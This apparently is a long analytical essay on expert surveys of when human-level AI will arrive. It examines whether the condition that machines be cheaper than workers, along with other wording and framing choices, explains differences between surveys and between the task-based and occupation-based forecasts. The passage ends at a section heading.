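Roodman and Bye estimate that in January 2025 a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. A scientist paid $50 an hour would have to answer each question in 22 seconds to match that cost. If 75% is good enough, the cost condition added no delay. The cost of the same score fell to $0.0004 a question in less than 18 months, but AI was already cheaper than the scientist.

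OpenAI ran a version of o3 called o3-high on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and Gundlach and colleagues put the cost at about $3,000 per task. Suppose a person paid $50 an hour solves such a puzzle in six minutes, for $5. The machine then costs 600 times as much. If its answers were good enough, it would match the person's cost after 2.5 years if its price fell by a factor of 13 a year, or after four years if it fell by a factor of 5 a year.

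The starting cost may also be rising. Gundlach and colleagues found that while reaching a given score gets cheaper, the cost of running each year's best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models are bigger and reason for longer. If each new achievement cost three times as much as the one a year before, and its cost then fell tenfold a year while people's wages for the work stayed the same, the lag would grow by almost half a year every year. After five years it would be 2.4 years longer.

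That calculation is probably too pessimistic for most work, since the tasks that machines master later also tend to take people longer. If a job costs ten times as much in wages and a machine uses ten times as many tokens to do it, *C*/*W* stays the same. In a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, who has argued that the cost of running AI will become a lasting burden, Epoch AI agrees that training unlocks new tasks largely by letting models make productive use of longer outputs. It adds that harder tasks often need more steps in any case. The cost condition depends on whether the machine's bill grows faster than the worker's, and we can't determine that from a benchmark on which only the machine's bill changes.

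### From benchmarks to jobs

All the rates above come from tests made up of tasks that nobody is paid to do. Some newer benchmarks use professional work, which is closer to the tasks in the HLMI definition.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of economically valuable tasks, covers 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience supplied the tasks from their own work. The best models of 2025 produced work that approached these experts' in quality, and quality was improving at a roughly steady pace.

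Patwardhan and colleagues also asked whether models could do the tasks more cheaply and quickly than experts. They compared a model under human oversight with an expert working alone. This is the comparison an employer would want, but HLMI requires machines to work unaided. The experts are also harder to match in quality than typical workers, though presumably easier to undercut.

In the same month, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) set out to measure how far AI can automate remote work. A measure of automation in dollars depends on quality as well as price, and quality can easily matter more. Suppose a client needs ten projects for which freelancers charge $400 each, and AI can do one of them acceptably for $40. Using AI for that project cuts the total bill from $4,000 to $3,640, a saving of 9%. If the AI became free, the saving would rise only to 10%, but if it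 could do a second project for $40, the saving would double to 18%. As long as AI fails at most of the work, further price cuts on the projects it can do add little to the saving.

Neither benchmark can yet give a value of *g* for professional work, because only eleven models in the data Zhu collected had a GDPval score and only twelve had a Remote Labor Index score.

An older study addressed the cost question for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) argued that lists of jobs "exposed" to AI can't predict how fast automation will spread, and estimated which vision tasks would be worth automating. According to *Rethinking AI's impact*, an account of the study by MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), automation made economic sense for only about 23% of the wages paid for tasks that involve vision, and people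 were still more economical for the rest.

The 23% dates from 2024, before several of the price falls described above, so it is a poor guide to vision today, though the reasoning behind it is less dated. In a summary published by Brookings, a research institute in Washington, the researchers expect automation to come in two phases. Firms first automate tasks where it is already profitable, and then progress slows because the remaining tasks need large cost reductions or new business models. For example, one supplier might serve many firms, so that each pays only a small part of the cost of building the system. The lag could then end without any fall in the price of computing, and a formula based on token prices would not capture that.

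### Robots

Physical work requires a machine with a body, and bodies get cheaper slowly. The best comparison in the evidence above is with lithium batteries, which are only a component. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, a report on Roodman's study, says their price fell about a hundredfold between 1991 and 2024. That is about 13% a year. At this rate, a robot that started at ten times the worker's cost would take 16.5 years to match it, so the 20% a year in the earlier illustration is not especially pessimistic. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, a rate that would close a tenfold gap in just under six years.

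A robot has both kinds of cost, so a single *g* can mislead. Suppose a robot costs $4,000 for a job that a person does for $400, and that $3,700 of this is computing and $300 is the body, including maintenance and power. If computing gets ten times cheaper each year, the robot costs $670 after one year and $337 after two, even if its body gets no cheaper. Suppose instead that the body accounts for $900 of the $4,000. Even with free computing, the robot would cost more than twice as much as the worker. The wait then depends almost entirely on how fast the body gets cheaper, and at 20% a year it is at least 3.6 years.

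### When does the condition matter?

For tasks that need only software, the most relevant price studies suggest that the cost condition would delay the date by about two or three years if the machine starts out a hundred times as expensive as a human, and not at all if it starts out cheaper. That delay is short compared with the 18 years between the 2024 survey and its 50% year of 2042, or with the 17-year gap that a change of framing produced in 2023. A respondent who forgot about cost would therefore have given a date only slightly too early.

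The same two-year lag matters more for near dates. The 2023 survey put a 10% chance on HLMI by 2027, four years ahead, and a two-year lag is half that time. Even if machines are good enough at everything by 2028, a forecast of HLMI by that year may be wrong because they are not yet cheap enough.

The cost condition can matter even for distant dates if the last tasks to be automated are physical. Suppose a researcher expects robots to be the final obstacle, allows ten years for capable robots to become cheaper than people, and gives 2042 as the date for HLMI. That researcher must believe that machines will be *able* to do everything by about 2032.

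## Do surveys without the cost condition give earlier dates?

If respondents take the cost condition into account, surveys that omit it should tend to give earlier dates. Grace and colleagues expected any less demanding definition to have this effect, all else being equal. Between 2012 and 2019, five teams asked about human-level AI without mentioning cost, and four of them asked AI researchers, so their results can be used to check this.

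### Five surveys that leave cost out

Grace and colleagues modelled their definition on the one in the oldest of these surveys, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would exist that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". In 2012 and 2013 they sent the question to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two AGI conferences, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. Across the 170 responses, the median year for a 50% chance of such machines was 2040. The median was also 2040 for the AGI group, but 2050 for the most cited authors. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should perhaps have explained "most", which could mean most existing professions or the ones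 that most people work in.

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) reused their definition in a survey run in January and February 2017. The median year given for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2061 among 200 authors from two leading AI conferences and 2065 among 101 robotics experts. It was 2039 among 548 readers of a news article about a poker-playing program, whom Walsh had invited to take part.

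The American public expected such machines even sooner. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, both of whom worked on the 2016 ESPAI paper, asked 2,000 Americans about machines that do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than today's median human. Their results appear in *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The median respondent gave a 54% chance of such machines existing by 2028. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using ESPAI's method, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2026.

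For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 when AI systems could feasibly do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people currently do for pay, at least as well as a typical human. The median answers from the 164 people who completed the questionnaire were 10, 25 and 50 years, or 2028, 2043 and 2068.

The fifth survey's respondents are the most similar to ESPAI's. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors, mostly in September and October 2019, and obtained a 50% year of 2060. They also asked some of the 2016 ESPAI respondents the original question again.

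| Survey | When asked | Respondents | Milestone | Cost condition | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 responses from four groups | Most professions, at least as well as a typical human | No | 2040 |
| ESPAI | 2016 | 352 AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes | 2061 |
| Walsh | 2017 | 200 AI experts | As in Müller and Bostrom | No | 2061 |
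| Walsh | 2017 | 101 robotics experts | As in Müller and Bostrom | No | 2065 |
| Walsh | 2017 | 548 readers of a news article | As in Müller and Bostrom | No | 2039 |
| GovAI | 2018 | 2,000 Americans | Almost all economically relevant tasks, better than the median human | No | 2026 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 164 conference attendees | 90% of paid tasks, at least as well as a typical human | No | 2043 |
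| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | The same people | 99% of paid tasks, at least as well as a typical human | No | 2068 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 289 AI researchers | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid human | No | 2060 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 49 respondents from 2016 | As in ESPAI | Yes | 2076 |

Surveys without the cost condition do not consistently give earlier dates. Of the six dates researchers gave without it, three are earlier than ESPAI's 2061 (one by only a year), one is the same, and two are later.

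The answers from Walsh's AI experts are the hardest to reconcile with the view that the cost condition delayed the ESPAI date. They answered about eight months after the ESPAI respondents, and their milestone was easier in every respect: most professions instead of every task, "at least as well" instead of "better", and no limit on cost. Yet both surveys gave 2061. The exact match is partly luck, because Walsh offered a short list of dates and had to interpolate between 2050 and 2075. But Walsh's figure is a median of individual answers, and Grace and colleagues' median for 2016 was 2057, so on the same measure the easier milestone was forecast four years later.

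Walsh's result is also 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's, although both use the same definition. Walsh had suspected that Müller and Bostrom's date was early because 72 of their 170 responses came from the AGI conferences, whose participants might be inclined to expect general AI soon. That can't be the whole explanation, because the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave 2050, 11 years before Walsh's AI experts. However, there were only 29 of these authors.

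### The closest pair

Zhang and colleagues' new respondents are a better match for those of 2016, since both groups had published at the same two conferences. Their abstract describes the milestone as machines doing "every or almost every task humans are able to do currently", which leaves unclear whether cost counted. The questionnaire had no cost condition. It required machines to be "collectively able" to perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, each "better than the median human paid to do that task in 2019". A note defined these tasks as the ones in O\*NET, a database of the tasks that make up American occupations. Respondents had to ignore tasks that law or culture reserves for humans, such as jury service.

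The definition sets no limit on what a machine may cost to run. "Economically relevant" only restricts which tasks count. The $900 machine would meet the definition, provided the worker it is compared with is typical of the trade.

Under the 2019 milestone, unlike HLMI, machines can fail at almost a tenth of tasks, are compared with the median worker, and can cost any amount. Each of these differences should make the date earlier if it has any effect. But the 2019 date is 2060, two years later than the 2016 date, which Zhang and colleagues recalculated as 2058.

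Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 result because they had changed how they combined answers. They drew the group's curve from the median of each of the two gamma parameters, instead of averaging the respondents' curves, so that extreme answers would count for less. The two surveys' curves are close along their whole length. The 10% year is 2034 in the 2019 survey and 2032 in the 2016 one, and the 90% years are 2107 and 2106. Two tests of the difference between the curves gave p-values of 0.60 and 0.65, which means that if there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time.

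The comparison between the 2016 and 2019 surveys is too insensitive to rule out an effect of the cost condition on the 2016 date. It also shows no effect from requiring all tasks rather than 90% of them, and it is hard to believe that this made no difference. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues raised the share of tasks from 90% to 99%, the median wait doubled from 25 years to 50. Their respondents saw the two percentages on successive pages and could hardly overlook the change, whereas the researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2019 saw one definition each.

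### The researchers who answered twice

The easier wording may also have led to earlier dates, but a general shift toward later forecasts between 2016 and 2019 could have hidden the effect. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of such a shift. They wrote to all 352 of the 2016 respondents and repeated the original question, including the cost condition. They received 84 replies and could match 49 to complete forecasts from 2016. The 50% year for these 49 people had moved from 2062 to 2076.

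In 2019, two groups of researchers answered at about the same time, and the group given the cost condition chose a date 16 years later than the group without it. Some of that gap existed before the wording changed, because in 2016 the 49 had already given a date four years later than the sample as a whole (2062 against 2058). If they were still four years more pessimistic than their colleagues in 2019, the wording would have to explain the other 12 years. On this reading, the whole field had become more pessimistic since 2016, and the easier definition hid this change.

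Those 12 years are weak evidence. The move from 2062 to 2076 is itself not statistically significant (p is about 0.1 on both tests), and it comes almost entirely from the 22 people given the fixed-years framing, whose average probability of HLMI within 40 years fell from 42% to 25%. Among the 27 people given the fixed-probabilities framing, the median time until a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 47 years to 40, which gives a slightly earlier calendar date.

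The 2022 wave of ESPAI also counts against a general loss of confidence. Its respondents came from the same two conferences and read the original wording, and they gave 2059 or 2060. If researchers had become more than a decade more pessimistic by 2019, they would have had to change their minds again within three years. Chance is a simpler explanation for the 2076. The two groups of 2019 also differ in background. Of the new respondents, 39% had studied in Asia as undergraduates, compared with 14% of the earlier respondents who replied again, and researchers who studied there tend to give earlier dates.

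If opinion was stable from 2016 to 2022, the small gap between 2058 and 2060 suggests that researchers who see only one definition don't adjust their dates much for details such as cost or the share of tasks.

### An early date with the cost condition

A survey run between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 allows the reverse comparison, because it kept the cost condition but asked different people. Its 421 respondents forecast AI progress in 2025 and also gave the year by which they thought HLMI was 50% likely. According to a review by Epoch AI, half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040.

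Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), who ran the survey, print the question in *AI 2025 Forecasts*. It refers to machines that can accomplish "every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers", so a lack of cheap robots would not delay this milestone. Epoch AI quotes the milestone more broadly, as "every task", as in ESPAI, and remarks that it seemingly includes robotics. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which announced the next round, keeps the word "cognitive" but leaves out cost, defining the milestone as "AIs being better than humans at every cognitive task".

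The fourth wave of ESPAI, run in December 2024 in the middle of this survey, gave a date of 2042. Both surveys' questions contain the cost condition, but their dates are 12 years apart. The forecasters had mostly heard of the survey through the organisers' newsletter, X accounts and personal networks. Nearly three-quarters said they had some experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Three-quarters of all respondents saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. People with such views are probably more likely than the average researcher to follow a newsletter about AI forecasts and to expect fast progress.

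The question format may also explain part of the gap. Binksmith and colleagues asked only for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, which is the fixed-probabilities framing. In ESPAI's 2023 wave, respondents given that framing put HLMI 17 years away, seven years sooner than the combined figure. A similar difference in 2024 would account for more than half of the 12-year gap, and the restriction to cognitive tasks could account for some of the rest.

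A forecaster can give an early date and still account for cost. For example, one who says 2030 and allows two years for software to become cheap enough expects machines to be good enough at every cognitive task by about 2028.

### Why these comparisons can't isolate cost

Several other things change from one survey to the next, and each of them can move the date by more than cost plausibly would.

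The choice of respondents may also affect the dates. Zhang and Dafoe of GovAI considered whether different definitions might explain why the American public gave such early dates. They noted that ESPAI's definition was stricter because it required machines to be "better than all humans at all tasks", but didn't mention cost. They doubted that definitions explained the gap, partly because it was so large. They also cited a 2017 pilot study in which another American sample was similarly optimistic, and said that it used the 2016 ESPAI definition. But the definition they print for the pilot refers to computers with "the intelligence of an average human being", and contains neither "every task" nor the cost condition, so the pilot can't show that cost makes no difference. Walsh offers better support for their view, since the AI experts and the readers of the online news article were given the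 same definition and still differed by 22 years. Other groups differ less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for people with outstanding forecasting records, assuming that AGI arrives this century.

The dates also depend on the tasks and the human standard. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey, raising the threshold from 90% to 99% of tasks added 25 years, and asking for one broadly capable system instead of a collection of narrower ones added 7.5 years to the 90% date. Müller and Bostrom describe an earlier survey of 21 participants in a 2009 AGI conference, who gave 2030 for a machine that could pass a school exam for nine-year-olds and 2045 for one that could do research worthy of a Nobel Prize.

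The year of the survey also affects the dates. ESPAI's date became 13 years earlier in about sixteen months, with no change in the definition. Zhang and colleagues found a similar shift for narrow tasks. In 2019 they asked when a task would be "achieved and made public" instead of when it would be feasible. This stricter standard should have made the dates later, but they became earlier for 13 of the 18 tasks that could be compared. The date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller became almost 25 years earlier.

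The gap between two surveys is roughly the sum of all these influences:

gap = cost + share of tasks + human standard + respondents + year + question format + chance

In the closest pair of surveys, the one without the cost condition gives a date two years later. Dropping the condition might have made the date three years earlier and the lower share of tasks ten years earlier, while growing pessimism made it 15 years later. All three effects might instead be close to zero. We can't tell which is the case because we know only the total.

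Requiring AI to be cheaper probably adds only a few years for software. Even a ten-year delay for robots would be hard to detect in the table, because the dates from researchers whose definitions omit cost already range from 2040 to 2068.

Zhang and colleagues came close to a proper test by using both wordings in one survey, but the wording each respondent received depended on whether that person had taken part in 2016. If they had given the 2016 definition to a random half of the new respondents, the difference between the halves would have measured the effect of the wording as a whole. To measure the effect of cost alone, they would have needed a third version, the 2016 definition without the words "and more cheaply".

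## Why do tasks and occupations get dates decades apart under the same cost condition?

ESPAI includes a split-ballot experiment, which the 2019 survey lacked. AI Impacts asks one randomly chosen group about all tasks (HLMI) and another about all occupations (FAOL). Both definitions require machines to be cheaper than human workers, so the experiment doesn't vary cost, yet the dates are more than half a century apart.

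| Wave | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL | Gap in years | Years from the survey to FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 93 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 74 |

The FAOL dates for the first three waves come from Grace and colleagues, and the 2024 date comes from Portfolio. A forecasting market question, *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, gives 2138 for the 2016 wave, but this two-year difference is small compared with the 75-year gap between the dates for tasks and occupations.

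The gap in years has narrowed since 2022, but only because both dates are now closer. The gap has grown relative to how far away the dates are. Respondents put FAOL 2.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2016 and 4.1 times as far away in 2024. The two dates also don't always move together. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 28 years later.

### The answers before any processing

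The published years come from fitted and averaged curves, which might have created or exaggerated the gap. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports respondents' original answers from the 2023 data. The table gives the median answer, with the 15th and 85th percentiles in brackets.

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 (2 to 20) | 40 (10 to 100) |
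| Years until a 50% chance | 20 (7 to 50) | 70 (20 to 200) |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 (15 to 100) | 100 (35 to 500) |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% (0 to 50%) | 0% (0 to 10%) |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% (4 to 75%) | 2% (0 to 30%) |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% (10 to 95%) | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% (0 to 60%) |

The gap appears in both framings, so the curves did not create it, but they widened it somewhat. The medians for a 50% chance are 50 years apart, while the published dates are 69 years apart. Averaging gives weight to people who expect FAOL extremely late, and some of them entered numbers so large that the mean wait for a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000 years.

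Adamczewski also found that the FAOL answers are polarised. For 2080 and 2100, one cluster of respondents gives FAOL almost no chance and another thinks it nearly certain. The HLMI answers show no such split. Something in the FAOL questions seems to lead some respondents to imagine a much more distant event. Disagreement about whether machines will ever do everything seems a less likely explanation, because respondents were assigned to the two groups at random and such disagreement should have split the HLMI group too.

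### Is an occupation more than its tasks?

By logic alone, FAOL should come no later than HLMI. A surgeon's work consists of tasks such as examining patients, operating and writing notes. If machines do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do the surgeon's job. For any number of years *t*, a consistent forecaster should therefore hold that

P(FAOL within *t* years) ≥ P(HLMI within *t* years)

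The two groups' answers show the opposite. Grace and colleagues call this surprising and say they don't know the reason. They write that the difference would seem to be a framing effect if the two terms refer to the same event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also cites the answers about full automation in discussing framing effects.

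In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between tasks and occupations is debatable. One possible explanation for the gap is that a job involves more than its separate tasks, since somebody has to decide what to do next, cope with surprises and answer for the result. Deciding and coping are tasks too, and HLMI covers every task, so this explanation works only if respondents took "task" to mean a small, well-defined piece of work. Machine-learning researchers quite possibly did, since they often use the word for a benchmark problem.

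Respondents expected single occupations to become automatable much sooner than all occupations together, so the word "occupation" does not by itself add decades to the forecasts. Respondents in the FAOL group also forecast when machines could replace retail salespeople, under the same cost condition. Among those who estimated probabilities for fixed years, the median for retail salespeople was 50% within 20 years and 90% within 50 years, compared with 2% and 10% for all occupations.

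That is a reasonable way to treat the word "all", since a single job that machines can't do is enough to prevent FAOL. A single task can likewise prevent HLMI, but the respondents asked about HLMI seem to have given this less weight. In answers to other questions in the 2023 survey, machines had an even chance of being able to install a new home's wiring within 17 years, write a high-quality machine-learning paper within 19, and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22. The even-chance date for HLMI, which includes all three, was only 24 years away. If three independent tasks each have an even chance of being feasible by some year, the chance that all three are feasible by then is one in eight. Progress on one task usually goes with progress on others, so the real figure would be higher, but a date for *every* task should still fall well after the date for the hardest one.

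Respondents even placed one narrow task later than HLMI. They gave machines an even chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. The two dates are logically consistent, because machines might outdo human workers at everything without solving a problem that had defeated every human. Still, none of these narrow tasks has a cost condition. If respondents had worked out the HLMI date by taking the date for the hardest task and adding time for machines to do it cheaply, we would expect a larger margin than two years.

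I read this as a sign that HLMI works as a name for human-level AI in general, while FAOL makes people look for exceptions.

 The order of the questions may have strengthened that difference.

### The questions that came first

Before forecasting FAOL, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to name an existing occupation they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable, and estimate a date for that too. The HLMI group did not answer such questions before its forecast.

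Grace and colleagues suggest that thinking through specific examples may have shifted people's expectations, which fits the evidence well. FAOL arrives with the last occupation, and just before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to pick a candidate for the last occupation and commit to a year for it. An earlier date for FAOL would have contradicted that answer. Respondents asked about HLMI, by contrast, could answer without thinking of a single difficult task.

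On this account, the FAOL group answers more carefully than the HLMI group, though not necessarily more accurately. Someone who has just pictured the job that is hardest to automate may overestimate how long automating it will take. To find out how much the preliminary questions matter, AI Impacts could omit them for a random half of the FAOL group, or ask the HLMI group to name the task they expect to be automated last before they give a date.

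### The instruction about undisrupted science

Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". FAOL respondents could allow for wars, economic collapse or anything else that might halt research, which may have made their dates later.

A rough calculation shows how much disruption they would have to expect. Suppose that both groups hold the same views, that a disruption stops progress for good, and that *q* is the probability of one happening before machines get there. Then

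P(FAOL within *t* years) = (1 − *q*) × P(HLMI within *t* years)

In the fixed-years framing, the mean probabilities within ten years were 18.3% for HLMI and 6.0% for FAOL, so *q* is about 67%. Within twenty years they were 34.7% and 12.3%, so *q* is about 65%. If a disruption only delayed progress, *q* would have to be higher.

The FAOL group had not received the instruction, yet its median answer gave retail salespeople a 90% chance of being automatable within 50 years. Hardly anyone who saw a two-in-three chance of science collapsing would give that answer, so the missing instruction may account for a few years of the gap, but not for most of it.

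### Physical work and adoption

Grace and colleagues give two more explanations in the preprint, based on their experience testing the questions. The 2025 peer-reviewed version omits them.

One possible explanation is that people think of physical manipulation when they imagine automating occupations, but not tasks. The label "high-level machine *intelligence*" might encourage this, since it suggests thinking more than physical work. If so, HLMI respondents would have estimated when software would be capable enough, while FAOL respondents would have estimated when both software and robots would be.

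The occupations that respondents named as likely to be among the last automated give this idea little support. AI Impacts sorted them into O\*NET's job families. Computer and mathematical work came first with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment, sports and media with 39. None of these five families is a manual trade such as construction or repair, though surgeons and many laboratory scientists work with their hands. Respondents may have tended to name their own profession, but most do not seem to have expected robotics to be the main source of delay.

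Alternatively, respondents may take FAOL to require adoption, although the definition tells them to "think feasibility". The name makes this mistake easy, because "full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody works. Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*, a press account of the 2023 results, describes FAOL as technically possible automation but explains the gap by saying that jobs need not all disappear at once. That could explain the gap if respondents had forecast when jobs would disappear, but the survey asked them when automation would be feasible.

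A misreading of this kind would help to explain the polarised answers. Respondents who think the question is about a world without human workers might well answer "never", while those who follow the instruction give a date in this century. The misreading is harder to reconcile with the early dates for retail salespeople, whose employers would also need time to replace them. But replacing the last worker in every occupation is a much bigger change than replacing most shop staff, so adoption could still delay FAOL far more than it delays the automation of any single job.

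According to Portfolio, the researchers still find it unclear after the fourth wave why the gap is so large, and say that differences in the definitions and questions may contribute.

### One date or two?

If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, it is odd to publish two dates for it, so Adamczewski combines the individual answers to both questions. He resamples the smaller FAOL group to give the questions equal weight, and takes the median of the resulting curves instead of the mean. He also replaces the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass exactly through each respondent's three points, but this change makes little difference. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

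Adamczewski's main argument is that readers will remember one number however the results are presented, and if given two, they can choose the one that suits them. Most have chosen HLMI. When Grace (2022) announced the results of the second wave, she conceded that the headline forecast "biasedly" left out the conceptually similar FAOL answers. Adamczewski adds that AI Impacts already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ greatly, so anyone who objects to merging across wordings should object to that as well.

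There are still good reasons to keep the dates separate. If some FAOL respondents were thinking of adoption, the combined date averages forecasts of two different events. Only the HLMI forecast assumes that science continues undisrupted. Where opinion is polarised, a median can also fall between the two clusters, at a probability that few people hold. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion on the question "undefined or unstable", and he wants the separate results to stay available. He has only moderate confidence that combining them is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean. He advises against quoting 2073 alone, and prefers to say that full automation will most likely become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

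Outside evidence weakly favours the HLMI date. Grace and colleagues compare their results with other judgement-based forecasts, whose median years run from 2031 to 2060. The HLMI dates are similar to these, while the FAOL dates are later than all of them. But those forecasts mostly concern general or transformative AI, and they may share HLMI's weakness if the forecasters did not consider the most difficult job.

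The combined range is a fairer single headline figure than the HLMI date alone, but it hides the effect of wording, so the separate dates are far more useful for studying that effect.

### Could people be applying the cost condition unevenly?

Both definitions include the cost condition, so its presence can't explain why their dates differ. It could still contribute to the gap if respondents apply it to occupations but forget it for tasks.

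This is plausible because an occupation has a wage and an employer, which bring cost to mind, whereas a task may suggest only a test that a machine passes or fails. The FAOL definition also states the condition twice, while the HLMI definition states it only once.

But uneven attention would produce a gap of decades only if respondents also believed that machines will remain more expensive than people for decades after they become good enough. The median raw answers are 50 years apart. If a machine's cost fell by just 20% a year, it would have to start at about 70,000 times the worker's cost to take 50 years to match it. If the cost fell fivefold a year, which is slow according to the most relevant studies of software, the starting multiple would have 35 digits. It is unlikely that any respondent had such an expensive machine in mind.

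The cost lag would also have to delay the last occupations but not ordinary ones, because the FAOL group gave early dates for retail salespeople under the same cost condition. Yet respondents most often named computer and mathematical work as the job family likely to be among the last, and the lag should be short there because that work is mostly software.

A respondent could reach a very late date more easily by believing that some machines will never be cheaper than people. A robot surgeon, for example, might need a body and maintenance that always cost more than a human surgeon's time. Some of the people who gave FAOL almost no chance by 2100 may believe this, but we can't distinguish them in the numbers from people who doubt that machines will ever be skilled enough, or from people who were thinking of adoption.

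Uneven attention to cost therefore probably explains at most a few years of the gap, or perhaps ten or more for respondents who expected robots to come last. But the gap also shows that the logical meaning of a phrase is a poor guide to its effect on answers. Asking about occupations instead of tasks should have left the date unchanged or made it slightly earlier, but together with a few preliminary questions it made the date between 56 and 104 years later. The words "and more cheaply" should add two or three years for software, but in a survey they could add nothing if nobody notices them, or several decades if they make people think of the whole labour market.

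## Do respondents, and those who cite them, take the cost condition into account?

A respondent might miss the words "and more cheaply", or read them and give them no weight. The published dates alone don't show which happened. AI Impacts has released a little information about how people interpret its questions.

### What the trial respondents said

In its October 2025 FAQ, AI Impacts says in one sentence that trial respondents took the survey while telling the team what they thought the questions meant and how they were arriving at their answers. Think-aloud testing like this is a good way to find out whether anyone notices the cost condition, because a respondent working out when robots will be cheap enough will probably mention it. But the FAQ doesn't give the number of trial respondents, the questions they discussed, or any remark about cost.

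According to the paper on the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues tested that year's new questions in interviews with AI researchers and students. The HLMI question dates from 2016, so these interviews may not have covered it.

Two of the previous section's explanations for the late FAOL dates also draw on the team's experience of testing. People may think of physical work, or they may take FAOL to require adoption. Neither explanation concerns cost, but the second is relevant because the definition tells respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". If respondents can disregard that instruction, which has its own sentence, they can also overlook the three words about cost in the middle of a longer one.

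Critics of the survey seem to have paid little attention to cost. Grace answers ten criticisms in the FAQ, which she says covers the main concerns she knows about. They concern matters such as the response rate, the funders, and whether people who worry about AI are more likely to take part. None is about the definition of HLMI. Her own list of the survey's most serious weaknesses includes a problem of interpretation, but it concerns the phrase "extremely bad outcomes". It is unclear what respondents imagine when they read it, and some mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments.

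AI Impacts asks a random subset of respondents open questions about their answers. A quick search of the replies for words such as "cost", "price" and "cheap" could show how many of them mention cost. At least that many took cost into account, but the true number may be higher, since people may allow for cost without writing about it.

### Does an added condition change the answers?

A split-ballot experiment, in which only half of the respondents saw the words "and more cheaply", would test more directly whether respondents take cost into account. AI Impacts randomly varies several of its questions, but all the HLMI wordings it has published contain the cost condition, so the evidence is indirect.

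The survey's questions about human extinction are a useful comparison because two of the three versions add a condition to the first. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of the three. The first asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The second counts only cases caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and the third counts only the next 100 years. Each condition narrows the question, so the probability should be the same as in the first version or lower.

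| Version (2023) | Respondents | Share giving at least a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause the catastrophe | 1,321 | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 41% |

The time limit lowered the answers, as it should. If it had made no difference, chance would produce a gap of six points or more only about one time in a hundred. Specifying a narrower cause did not lower them. That version had a median answer of 10%, compared with 5% for the other two, though the four-point rise in the table could be due to chance (p is about 0.09). Perhaps respondents find losing control of a machine easier to picture than a catastrophe with no stated cause, and so judge it more likely.

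AI researchers can therefore respond sensibly to a few extra words, at least when the words come at the end of the question and set a limit in years. They don't always do so when the words suggest a story. The cost condition is short and concrete, like the time limit, but respondents read it before the question, in a definition where they also have to take in "every task", "better" and "unaided".

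AI Impacts has also randomly varied a definition. In 2023 it asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, which it defined partly through examples. Half of the respondents saw four examples, and the other half also saw a fifth, about bias in AI. The two groups' answers did not differ. An attentive reader had little reason to answer differently after seeing one more example, so this result does not show that respondents don't read definitions.

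### Reasons to think that respondents read it

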